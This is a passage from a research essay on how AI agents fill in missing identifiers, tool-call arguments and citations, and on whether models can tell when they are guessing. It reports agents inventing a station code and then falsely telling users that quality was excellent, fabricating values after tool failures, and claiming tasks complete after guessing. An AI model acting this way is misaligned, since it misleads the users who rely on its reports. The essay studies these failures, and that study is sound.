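The simplest safeguard is to give the edition its own field. Readers may not notice that "ASME B16.34" lacks an edition in running text, but an empty cell in a table's edition column is easy to see. *Machine-Interpretable Engineering Design Standards for Valve Specification* (Gjerver, Frostad and colleagues, 2025) includes such a column in its list of standards intended for software to read: 2020 for ASME B16.34, which sets pressure limits for valves, and 2021 for API 6D, which covers pipeline valves. The standards are used to check valve data sheets automatically. One data sheet, for a ball valve in an oil and gas plant, limits the pressure to 18.4 bar at 50 °C based on ASME B16.34, so anyone checking that limit needs to know which edition it came from.

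A single valve can refer to as many as 20 standards and data sheets. If an assistant added 20 years from memory and had a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct list would be

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

or about one in three. Gjerver and colleagues label their column "Current version", which will go out of date as publishers revise the standards. An assistant that fills in such a field should add the date of its check.

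DRCY is a commercial system of AI agents that reviews circuit diagrams before a company has the boards made. It looks up each component before analyzing it. One agent extracts the part number from the diagram, then a locator searches component libraries, such as the distributor DigiKey's or the customer's own, before the system fetches the datasheet. The agents can therefore compare each pin with the manufacturer's description without relying on recall.

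One datasheet often covers a whole family of parts, so finding it doesn't identify the suffix. The ATmega328P's reset input is pin 1 on the PU version and pin 29 on the AU version, and Microchip prints both layouts in the same document. DRCY scores each datasheet extraction for completeness, tries up to five times if the score is too low, and keeps the best attempt. A thorough extraction of the wrong pin layout could score very well. Several agents then review the same group of components and another reconciles their findings, but they all work from the same extraction, so they could agree on the same mistake. It would help to compare the package in the part number with the one in the extraction, and to report any part number that has no package code.

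*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts circuit diagrams from written requests. Its search tool returns parts from the library of KiCad, a free circuit design program, with their pins and possible footprints, so the agent can see that it still has to choose a package. A second tool summarizes the datasheet. If that fails, the tool reports the component as unavailable "instead of silently inventing information", and the agent can try another component. This works well for a request such as "add a temperature sensor". But if the user named a particular part, the agent should also tell them about the substitution, because otherwise the missing datasheet will still lead to a wrong match.

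Neither system shows how often a language model picks the wrong suffix. Dumont and colleagues give no accuracy figures. King and colleagues report that their best model produced an acceptable circuit on the first attempt 90% of the time across 20 tasks, and 72% of the time on the hard ones, but they scored whole circuits and didn't test incomplete part numbers. The IEEE case is one error in one book, so it doesn't give an error rate for editions. The percentages for papers and court cases can't be used to estimate either rate, because those tests mostly counted details that were false or didn't match, and a reference with the wrong suffix or edition may contain only real details.

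A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could remove the suffixes from catalogue part numbers, vary how much detail they give about the board, and count how often a model chooses the right suffix, chooses a wrong one, asks the user, or leaves it open. For standards, they could use editions published after the model was trained, since the model would be more likely to recall the old year. They could also include cases where the old year is right, because otherwise a model that always adds the newest year would get a perfect score.

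## Equipment codes and other values missing from an agent's tool call

When an AI agent looks something up for a user, it may complete an identifier inside an instruction to another program, where the user never sees it. A wrong suffix on a purchase order is at least visible to the buyer.

Such an instruction is a tool call. A tool is a program that the model can run, such as a database search, and the call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values the tool needs to do its job. For example,

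`get_station_performance(station_id="S4")`

requests the performance figures of one workstation in a factory. The developer describes each tool in a schema, which lists the arguments, states which ones are required and may restrict the values they accept. If the user hasn't supplied a required value, the model has to find it, ask for it or make it up.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that made up an equipment code. The agent, which ran Qwen3-32B, was part of a system for answering questions about simulated factories. It was asked for "non-conformance trends for the bonding station", meaning how often parts glued there had failed inspection. It searched the database for a station with the code BOND-1, but the station's code was S4. The search returned no rows, so the agent concluded that there were no defects and reported that the station's quality was excellent.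 In the simulated data, the bonding station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

Chethan also writes that the agent cited excessive curing temperatures and charted the types of failure. The agent can't have taken either from an empty result. It may have made them up as well, or Chethan's account may combine more than one answer.

### Why an invented query value is hard to notice

An engineer who reads "BOND-1" in a report may notice that the factory has no such station. When the code appears only in the agent's query, the engineer sees just the conclusion, "no defects". The database correctly returned no records for BOND-1, but the agent mistook that for a fact about S4. A reader can check a made-up court citation by looking up the volume and page, but "no defects" includes no such detail to look up.

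Commercial databases can fail in the same way. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched one for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. Searching for "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned none and no error message. When they wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size limit and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no limit. An agent has less reason to question thousands of plausible records than an empty result.

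Li and colleagues also tested what twelve models told users after such failures. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models said that no such records existed in 41% of runs, including 28% where they gave no caveat. In 12% they invented a figure. They tried a different value in only 11 runs, and none worked. The researchers had chosen an argument whose accepted values the service doesn't fully publish, so these percentages measure what happens after a failure, not how often failures occur.

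Agents fabricate less often when a tool's response signals that the tool has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Whether the tool's response signalled the failure accounted for almost all of the variation. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report reduced these fabrications about tenfold.

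An empty result is harder to handle because it is sometimes the right answer. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the search without the filter. If the line has recorded defects but BOND-1 has no records of any kind, the agent should suspect the code. It should at least write "no records under station code BOND-1", which gives the engineer a chance to spot the mistake.

### What the Siemens experiment measured

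Chethan then put 72 questions to Qwen3-32B, 12 for each of six simulated businesses, from an aerospace factory to a warehouse. The model answered every question twice, once with tools that accepted any text as a code and once with a schema that listed the valid codes and some information about each. With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 codes (43%), such as "TABLET-PRESS-1" for a station in a drug factory. With the list it invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

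The remaining free-text outcomes are hard to reconcile. The results table lists 31 invented codes, 27 valid queries with empty results and 14 correct results, for a total of 72. But according to the text, 27 of the 31 invented codes returned empty results and the other four caused database errors. If these are the same 27, then 27 other queries have no reported outcome. Also according to the text, the model produced a real code in only 14 cases, which would mean that 58 of the 72 codes (81%) were wrong. The breakdowns by industry and by type of tool both add up to 31, so that count is consistent. The number of correct results may be too high, because three of the 14 used a code from a different simulated business. Without them, 11 of 72 (15%) were correct.

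The comparison was lopsided whatever the exact counts, because only one set-up gave the model the codes. The words "bonding station" don't suggest "S4", so a model with free text could only guess or ask, and the results have no category for asking. The set-up with the list was guaranteed a count of zero, because a program rejects any code that isn't on the list.

Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of codes would probably have prevented most of the invented ones, and that the experiment didn't test intermediate options such as a few sample codes or a search through the factory's documents. The 43% applies to one fairly small model that newer ones outperform. Five of the six businesses had only six stations, and none of the questions was deliberately ambiguous, which also made the test easier.

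*SilentProbe* provides some evidence on cases between no list of accepted values and an enforced one. One tool's description gave a single example, "executive", of the eighteen or so department names it accepted, and the models failed in all 88 attempts to use it. They failed in only 9 of 178 attempts with two other arguments, whose values were written out in ordinary prose. When Li and colleagues put the department names into the schema as a formal list, the models failed in none of 89 attempts. So telling the model the values seems to matter more than the format, although the prose figures come from different arguments. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, whose service they used to reach the databases.

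### How the resolve step works

The check in Chethan's system runs between the model and the database:

1. The agent calls a tool with the code BOND-1.
2. A program looks for BOND-1 in the factory's equipment list.
3. If the code is there, the program returns the item with its context, such as the kinds of defect that occur at that station, and the query runs.
4. If the code isn't there, the program blocks the query and returns an error containing the valid codes.
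5. The agent chooses one of them and tries again.

In Chethan's notation this is

resolve(parameter, version) → Node or Error(valid set)

where a node is an item on the list and the version is the edition of the list in use. The version stays the same throughout a conversation, so that a code can't change its meaning between two questions. The agent gets at most three rounds of tool calls per question, which stops it from retrying forever.

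In Szeider's direct export of bibliographic records, the model similarly supplied a short string and a program checked it against a record. Here the error also lists the valid options, which helps only if the model can tell what they mean. The error in Chethan's example lists just "S1, S2, S3, S4, S5, S6". A model without the station names would have one chance in six of guessing correctly, and any of the six would pass the check. Listing each code with its station name, as in "S4: Bonding", would solve the problem.

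Many services return much less information. The 14 rejections that Li and colleagues received from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", whereas all 113 rejections from Monid's checking program identified the faulty argument and listed its allowed values.

The resolve step also can't report ambiguity, because it receives the code the model chose and not the user's words. If the factory had a second bonding station, S7, the program would accept either code without detecting that the request fits both. Searching the station names for "bonding" and returning every match would be safer. The agent could then use a single match, show the user multiple matches, or say that it found none.

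### A valid code can still be the wrong one

Suppose the model picks S5. The code is on the list, so the database returns real records, but they come from the next station on the line, which inspects the parts after bonding. A list of valid codes therefore rules out fabricated codes but still allows wrong matches, which are harder to notice than an empty result.

Li and colleagues found an example in a car-search service whose description listed the options for a vehicle's condition as "used or new". The service also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned, but the description omitted it. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got plausible results of the wrong kind. Models assume that a list is complete if it looks complete, so when an entry is missing, they tend to choose the nearest wrong one. The error disappeared when the researchers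 supplied the full list.

When a model chooses a value from a list, the list should include an option for a value the user didn't specify. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, built agents for biomedical software that make every decision by multiple choice. A program collects possible values from the user's request and the tool's schema, adds "not specified", and has a model choose. If a required value is missing, the program asks the user for it in fixed wording. The researchers tested six models in this design on 174 requests that lacked a required value. The agents reported the missing value in 86% to 94% of cases, and each agent filled it in with another value from the request in only two to six cases.

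Ordinary agents, which write their tool calls as text, invented the missing value in up to 62% of the same requests. Tzanis and Klontzas counted their behaviour as correct in at most 5.7%. That figure may be too low, because many of these agents replied without calling a tool, and some of the replies may have been questions. They also received only the request and the tools, whereas the multiple-choice agents had a built-in rule to ask.

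A model may fail to choose "none" even when it is an option and the correct answer. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models requests in English and Korean that none of the available tools could serve. Restricting the models' output to the tool names and "None" clearly reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not clearly raise it in any. Lee tested how models choose tools, not arguments. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so larger models may not have this problem.

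### Tests that remove a required value

Researchers can test how an agent handles a missing value by deleting one from a complete request. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with older models in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*. When they deleted one value, GPT-3.5-Turbo called tools with values that didn't fit the task in about 58% of cases, compared with 21% when they only added distracting text.

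Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known test of tool calls in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. In the test's missing-parameter tasks, the user leaves out a required value and supplies it in a later message. For example, one user says "fill up my car" without giving the amount of fuel that the tool needs, and the agent should ask for it. In the missing-function tasks, a tool is unavailable for one turn, and the agent should say that it can't do what the user wants.

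The leaderboard's scoring doesn't check whether the agent did either. It compares the state of a simulated system with a reference, and skips the turn where the agent should not have called a tool. An agent can therefore invent a value, receive the real one in the next message, call the tool again and pass.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, measured the behaviour itself. (This is not the group that tested citations under date limits.) They used key phrases to sort each response into calling a tool, asking, refusing or confirming. They then counted the conversations in which the agent gave the right kind of response at least once, out of 200 for each type of gap:

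| Model | Value missing: asked | Value missing: passed | Tool missing: refused | Tool missing: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 45.5% | 26.0% | 45.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5% | 62.5% | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 41.0% | 36.5% | 52.0% |
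| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% |

xLAM-2-70b, a model trained specifically to call tools, passed more of the missing-value tasks than any other model in the study but asked in only 8.5% of them. It must have passed at least 66% of the conversations without asking anything. In a real system, its calls with invented values would already have taken effect.

GPT-5 almost always asked but passed only 41% of tasks with missing values. It passed only 53% of comparable tasks with nothing missing, so most of its failures probably come from the difficulty of long tasks rather than from asking.

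GPT-5.4 asked less than half as often as GPT-5. OpenAI promotes GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing less back and forth, which would fit this result, but the study doesn't test the cause. The difference disappeared in another benchmark, τ²-bench, where a simulated customer of an airline or a shop sometimes withholds information until the agent asks. Both models asked in all 36 of those tasks. How often a model asks evidently depends on the setting, so one benchmark isn't enough to establish its general tendency.

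Pass rates also vary with the software around the model. When Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks in *UniACE*, their own test framework, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.4%, compared with 36.3% in the original framework.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they consult the user. *MultiVerse* (2026) withheld information from agents that could consult a simulated user. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 47.7% of cases and OpenAI's Astra in 96.2%. These figures count any exchange with the user, whether or not the agent asked about the missing information. The researchers read 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5 and found that 22 asked for it. Some of the others reported that the task was complete when the model had guessed the missing value.

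Agents can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three older models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with unclear instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. By then, an agent may have acted on several guesses.

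Models may overlook missing values because nothing in the request points to them. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models handle explicit contradictions far better than missing information. An agent might therefore catch a user wrongly calling S4 the drilling station but miss that a request names no station.

### Asking, refusing and confirming

A user can supply a missing number but usually can't supply a missing tool, so asking for more details when a tool is missing wastes their time. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 91% of the missing-value conversations but refused in only 26% of those with a missing tool. Zhao and colleagues describe a conversation in which Qwen3-8B had to fill a car's tank and start the engine, but had no fuel tool. It started the engine and didn't mention the fuel. In another, xLAM-2-8b tried to buy shares with an ordering tool that the benchmark had withheld.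 When the tool became available, the model placed the order again, which left a duplicate.

The factory agent's response should depend on what is missing. If there are two bonding stations, it should ask which one the engineer means. If the database holds no inspection records for any station, the agent should say that it can't report on defects, because no answer from the engineer will help. If it only lacks a list of codes, it can reasonably ask for the code, because somebody who works on the line may know it.

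Confirming is useful when the agent has a likely value and is about to change something. The rules of τ²-bench require the customer's explicit consent before every change to the database, though breaking this rule doesn't affect the score. Zhao and colleagues found that in the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro obtained consent for every change, and Qwen3-14B for 28.8% of changes. A question such as "Stop S4, the bonding station, at 2 p.m.?" takes a second to answer and shows the user which code the agent has chosen.

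### When an agent should infer the value

If the factory has only one bonding station, the engineer's question was clear about which station it meant. It lacked only the database's code for the station, S4, which was in the equipment list. An agent with access to the list should look up the code and mention it in its answer, without asking the engineer anything.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, accepts a value if the user stated it, an earlier tool call returned it, it is a standard default or conversion, or it follows from known values by simple arithmetic. The arithmetic rule means that an agent told to "fill up my car" may not need to ask how much fuel to add. If other tools report that the tank holds 50 litres and contains 20, the agent can work out that it needs 30. A benchmark that always expects a question would penalize the agent for calculating the amount instead of asking.

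Codes from public standards are also fairly safe to infer. One service that Li and colleagues tested had a language setting with no documented values, and every model correctly used the ISO codes "en", "es" and "fr". A model has seen those codes many times in training, but it can't have learned one factory's private code for its bonding station that way, even if "BOND-1" looks like a natural choice.

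Leaving an argument out is safe only if the tool reports that it's missing. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) describes a tool that checked the status of users' jobs and silently assumed a fixed job type when it didn't receive one. In 267 queries, the tool looked in the wrong place for a job that existed, and in 252 of those, the model answered the user after the first failed lookup without trying again.

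Some models make the opposite mistake and fill in arguments they should leave empty. When Li and colleagues showed the models a tool with twenty arguments, two of the models in every call filled in values they couldn't have known, such as the marker for the next page of results, while five others never did. An empty optional argument normally means "no restriction", so an invented value can make a search fail or exclude records the user wanted.

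An assistant should need stronger evidence to infer a value when the call changes something. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to handle missing values, gives an example in which a user wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The untrained model added Apple, a guess supported only by the company's fame, like *Roe v. Wade* for "410 U.S. 1". When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added that too, and Apple stayed on the list.

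*EVA-Bench* gives its lowest rating to an invented value in a call that changes a record, even if the call succeeds. It is more lenient when a search with an invented value fails harmlessly. This fits the earlier rule that an agent needs to be surer when a wrong completion would do more harm. So an agent with good but incomplete evidence that the engineer means S4 can report that station's defects and name the code, but it should get confirmation before stopping the station.

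## Whether a model can tell that it is guessing a reference

An agent must be able to tell a remembered value from a guess in order to require more certainty before stopping a workstation than before reading its records. This ability matters less when the agent has access to a database, but the agent still has to notice when it needs to look something up, and some details aren't in any record it can reach.

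### Direct and indirect self-checks

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of testing whether a title was real, using only the model that had produced it. In the direct check, they asked the model whether the work existed, ten times in each of three wordings, and took the share of "yes" answers as the score. In the indirect check, they asked in three separate conversations who wrote the work, then had the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The indirect check is based on police interviews, where detectives ask witnesses separately to describe what they saw. A witness who remembers nothing can still say "yes", but two such witnesses will rarely invent the same details.

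One of their examples is "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model said the paper existed when asked directly. When asked who wrote it, the model named Gelles, Moitra and Sahai in one conversation, Rao and Yehudayoff in another, and four other people in a third. The lists don't overlap, so the indirect check scores the title at zero and classifies it as invented. Rao and Yehudayoff did write a textbook with almost the same title, which may be where the model got it.

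Each of six models supplied 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and the researchers counted a title as real if a web search found it. GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles by this test. The researchers then measured how well each check separated real titles from invented ones, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-4 reached 0.89 with the plainest direct question and 0.88 with the indirect check. The indirect check worked better for GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model, and averaging the two kinds of check worked best. Neither kind was much use with the smaller models.

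The indirect check fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and then, in all three conversations, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check also rejects some real works, because a model may remember a title without remembering who wrote it.

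A user with a partial reference usually has a real title but lacks the page numbers or DOI. An assistant could adapt the indirect check by asking itself for the missing page numbers in several separate conversations. Agrawal and colleagues considered adding questions about the year and venue, but warned that these can differ between versions of the same paper.

### Thirteen models judge a hundred references

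Later evidence on the direct question is much less encouraging. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time, and asked whether the combination of title, authors, year and venue was accurate. The models had web search on and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced.

Accuracy ranged from 27% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 56% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, with an average of 38%. GPT-5 scored 36%. Random guessing would give about 50%. ERNIE was the only model above that, because it rejected all 50 invalid references along with 44 of the 50 valid ones.

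Eight models scored below 40%. Random guessing would score about 50%, and the gap is too large to be bad luck, so something must have pushed the answers the wrong way. The choice of references may explain part of it. They came from an audit of published papers, in which a program flagged citations it couldn't match and people then checked them by hand. If the valid references were among those flagged, they were unusually hard to find. Some of the invalid citations in the audit were garbled versions of real papers, which may look more familiar than an obscure paper cited correctly. The search may also have worked badly. The researchers could only switch it on through an intermediary service, and in a related test GPT-5 invented more references with search and extended reasoning on than with both off.

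The result shows that a model's "yes, this reference is accurate" is very weak evidence when somebody else wrote the reference and any one of four fields may be wrong. It doesn't refute Agrawal and colleagues, who asked models about titles the models had just produced and checked only the title.

### Why repetition is evidence of memory

The indirect approach held up better. Xu and colleagues also asked the models for lists of references on 40 computer science topics, repeated each request several times, and measured how often the same titles came back:

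stability = 1 − (number of different titles / number of titles in total)

If a model supplies 120 titles over several runs and 60 of them are different, the stability is 0.5. For all 13 models, valid references recurred more than invented ones. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invented ones, and DeepSeek V3.1, which invented the fewest, scored 0.58 and 0.23. (A perfect 1 was impossible. Four identical lists of 30 titles score only 0.75.)

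A model picks each word at random, with some words far more likely than others. If it has seen a title and its authors together thousands of times, nearly all the probability falls on the right names, and they come up in every conversation. If it has never seen them together, many names are about equally plausible, and the answer changes each time. Getting the same answer every time therefore shows that the probability is concentrated on it, and memory is the most common reason.

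Repeated answers can also agree for other reasons. Hillier and Lieberman came up three times because a similar title led the model to them. The training text can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues found the same garbled title for a 2020 paper on a method called AugMix in 16 published papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of it. A model that remembered those papers accurately could still give the wrong title every time. If the answers disagree, the work may still exist, and the model may not know it well.

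### Neurons linked to errors in single fields

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of guessing inside the model. They collected about 108,000 references that nine open models had written from memory on 50 computer science topics. They checked every field against the bibliographic database OpenAlex, and used a model with web search for the doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed a sample of the verdicts and agreed with 93% of them. Nearly every model was least accurate on author lists, and even the best model got all the fields right in only about one reference in ten.

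They then fed that model, Qwen2.5-32B, its own references and trained probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, to predict whether a given field was wrong. The probes reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but were nearly useless on the others, at 0.46 to 0.59. So the model seems to have no general signal that it is making something up, and an assistant using these signals would need a separate detector for each field.

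The probes were tested on references that the model had already written, so they don't show that it could have detected a guess before writing it. They may also pick up patterns that have little to do with memory. The probe for years worked best in the second of the model's 64 layers, where the model has barely begun to process the text. This probe may have learned mainly that recent years are more often wrong, a pattern that Xu and colleagues found in their own data.

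To find the neurons responsible, Chen and colleagues measured how much each of the model's 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output while the model read a field. They fitted a regression that predicted errors from as few neurons as possible, and repeated it on 20 random halves of the data. They kept the neurons that the regression selected more than 60% of the time and that were more active when the field was wrong. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

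Finally they had the model write new references with a field's neurons switched off or made four times as active. The table shows how often that same field was correct:

| Field | Model unchanged | Field's neurons off | Field's neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
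| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching the neurons off improved titles and authors by about six points, hardly changed DOIs, and made years and venues slightly worse. Each test covered only about a hundred references, so six points is about six references and could be chance. The paper's claim that suppression improves performance "across fields" is therefore too strong. Amplifying the neurons caused a much larger drop, which affected every field. But the researchers didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, so part of the drop may come from disturbing the model in general. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced the share of correct author lists to zero.

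### The balance between answering and abstaining

A model may answer even when it has information that it should abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 3,000 questions from three datasets. Some couldn't be answered, either because nobody knows the answer or because the text supplied with the question didn't contain it.

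Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers defined a margin:

margin = (highest score of a word that begins an answer) − (highest score of a word that begins an abstention)

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer rather than abstain. The sign of the margin matched what the models did next in 97.6% of cases. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one unanswerable question. The scores are logarithmic, so its most likely way to begin an answer was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as its most likely way to begin an abstention.

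The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, so the models had relevant information. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Training that rewards guessing may be one cause.

To find the parts involved, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on the others. In one run they also pushed all the gates to open, and in another to close. They call the components whose gates did not move as pushed the commit-abstain circuit, which is typically about 5% of the model. The components that promote abstaining tend to act in later layers than those that promote answering, and often fail to outweigh them.

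With the abstaining components made up to three times as strong, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. They also declined 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%, so they had become more cautious but no better at judging when to abstain. Surprisingly, removing the answering components switched far more decisions from abstaining to answering than the other way. These components evidently help distinguish the two kinds of question as well as push towards an answer, so the circuit is less like a simple switch than its name suggests.

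A small separate network that took the circuit's activity as input did better than the models themselves. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more than when using the margin alone, and declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. On two new datasets, the improvement averaged 6.9 points.

Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer. A request for a missing page number nearly always has one, so the circuit may not react at all when a model invents a page number for a real paper. The neuron study covers such errors, but in only one model.

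Neither finding has been shown to hold for current frontier models. Chen and colleagues located the neurons in a 2024 model with 32 billion parameters, and the largest models Nguyen and colleagues extended their method to have 27 and 35 billion. Outside researchers can't repeat this work on Claude, GPT or Gemini because their developers don't release the weights.

### What current models do when they don't know

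Outsiders can measure only the behaviour of frontier models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of questions correctly, so it must have got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time (12 out of 21).

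On the harsher scale used earlier for references, where a wrong completion costs nine times what a right one earns, the best score on the benchmark becomes

0.79 − 9 × 0.12 = −0.29

per question, and the model would have done better to decline every time. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 behave very differently. They answered wrongly on only 4% of the questions that they failed to get right. At that rate, a model comes out ahead on the harsher scale as long as it knows the answer to more than about 26% of the questions. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, however. The next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most questions.

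The benchmark doesn't test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, did so with slightly older models. They asked each factual question 50 times and compared two signals: the confidence that the model stated, and how often it gave the same answer. To avoid flattering the second signal, they chose the most common answer from half of the responses and counted it in the other half. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. These are the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

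| Model | Correct | Gap, stated confidence | Gap, repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 51.5 points | 17.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 20.3 points | 34.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 37.7 points | 17.2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 60.6 points | 34.9 points |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 60.2 points | 51.2 points |

For four of the five models, how often a model repeated its answer was a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence, but both measures were far from accuracy for all five. Claude gave the same answer about 83% of the time and was right 48% of the time. The stated confidence figures may somewhat overstate the models' overconfidence, because the researchers counted a response without a readable confidence as 100%.

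*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also found that models from several families attach high confidence to wrong answers. Their stated confidence fell to nearly zero when they said they didn't know, so the number added little to what they had already said. Printing "confidence: 92%" beside a page number may therefore give the user hardly any information.

Larger models tend to do better, though newer ones don't always. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation.

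### Calibrated on average, overconfident on rare identifiers

Even a model with no gap at all on a test like this can be badly overconfident about the references that users most need help with. Suppose that a model completes 1,000 DOIs and claims 80% confidence in each:

| Papers | DOIs | Stated confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 800 | 80% | 720 | 90% |
| Rarely cited | 200 | 80% | 80 | 40% |
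| All | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, with confidence and accuracy both at 80%, but for the rarely cited papers its confidence is twice its accuracy.

At the earlier threshold of 75% for openly labelled guesses, where a right answer gains one point and an error loses three, this model would complete all 1,000 references. The well-known papers would gain 720 − 3 × 80 = 480 points, and the rarely cited ones would lose 3 × 120 − 80 = 280. Leaving the rarely cited references incomplete and marked would raise the total from 200 to 480, but the model's stated confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups. A user who works mainly on obscure papers would see far more errors than the 20% that the model's confidence implies.

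The numbers in the table are invented, but real models show the same pattern. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the products that models recommended were in a shop's catalogue. For users whose target item was among the least popular on Amazon, the share of real products fell from 52% to 28% for a Mistral model and from 50% to 40% for a Claude model, while the models' average confidence hardly changed. Across 48 tests, discarding low-confidence recommendations reduced the share of invented products by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of them it increased the share. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem with rare facts in general.

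An assistant could correct for this by using how often other papers cite the work, rather than relying on its own confidence. A developer who checks calibration should measure it separately for rare and well-known works, and for each field of the reference, since a model may get a paper's year right but guess its page numbers.

### Doubt about a fact and doubt about what the user meant

All of these measurements concern whether an answer is true. A completion can also be a wrong match, and the two risks multiply:

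chance of a right completion = chance of the right item × chance that its details are right

If a user gives the exact title and author of a rarely cited paper, the first factor is nearly 1, but the second may be about 0.75 for the page numbers, the rate Rao and Callison-Burch measured for such papers. For "410 U.S. 1", the second factor might be 0.99, because a good model can give the names and first pages of all four cases. If the cases are equally likely, the first factor is 0.25, so the chance of a correct completion is also about 0.25.

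The self-checks test only the second factor. A model asked whether *Roe v. Wade*, 410 U.S. 113, exists should say yes every time. If asked in separate conversations who wrote the Court's opinion, it should name Justice Blackmun each time. Both answers are true, but neither has any bearing on whether the paralegal's brief cited *Roe*.

Repeating the paralegal's original question doesn't solve the problem either. If the model answers *Roe* 50 times out of 50, that may show only how famous the case is. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that when "none of the above" was the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. Across the whole test, their confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the option they chose, but they were right 45% of the time when they chose from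 the least popular group of options and 3% of the time when they chose from the most popular.

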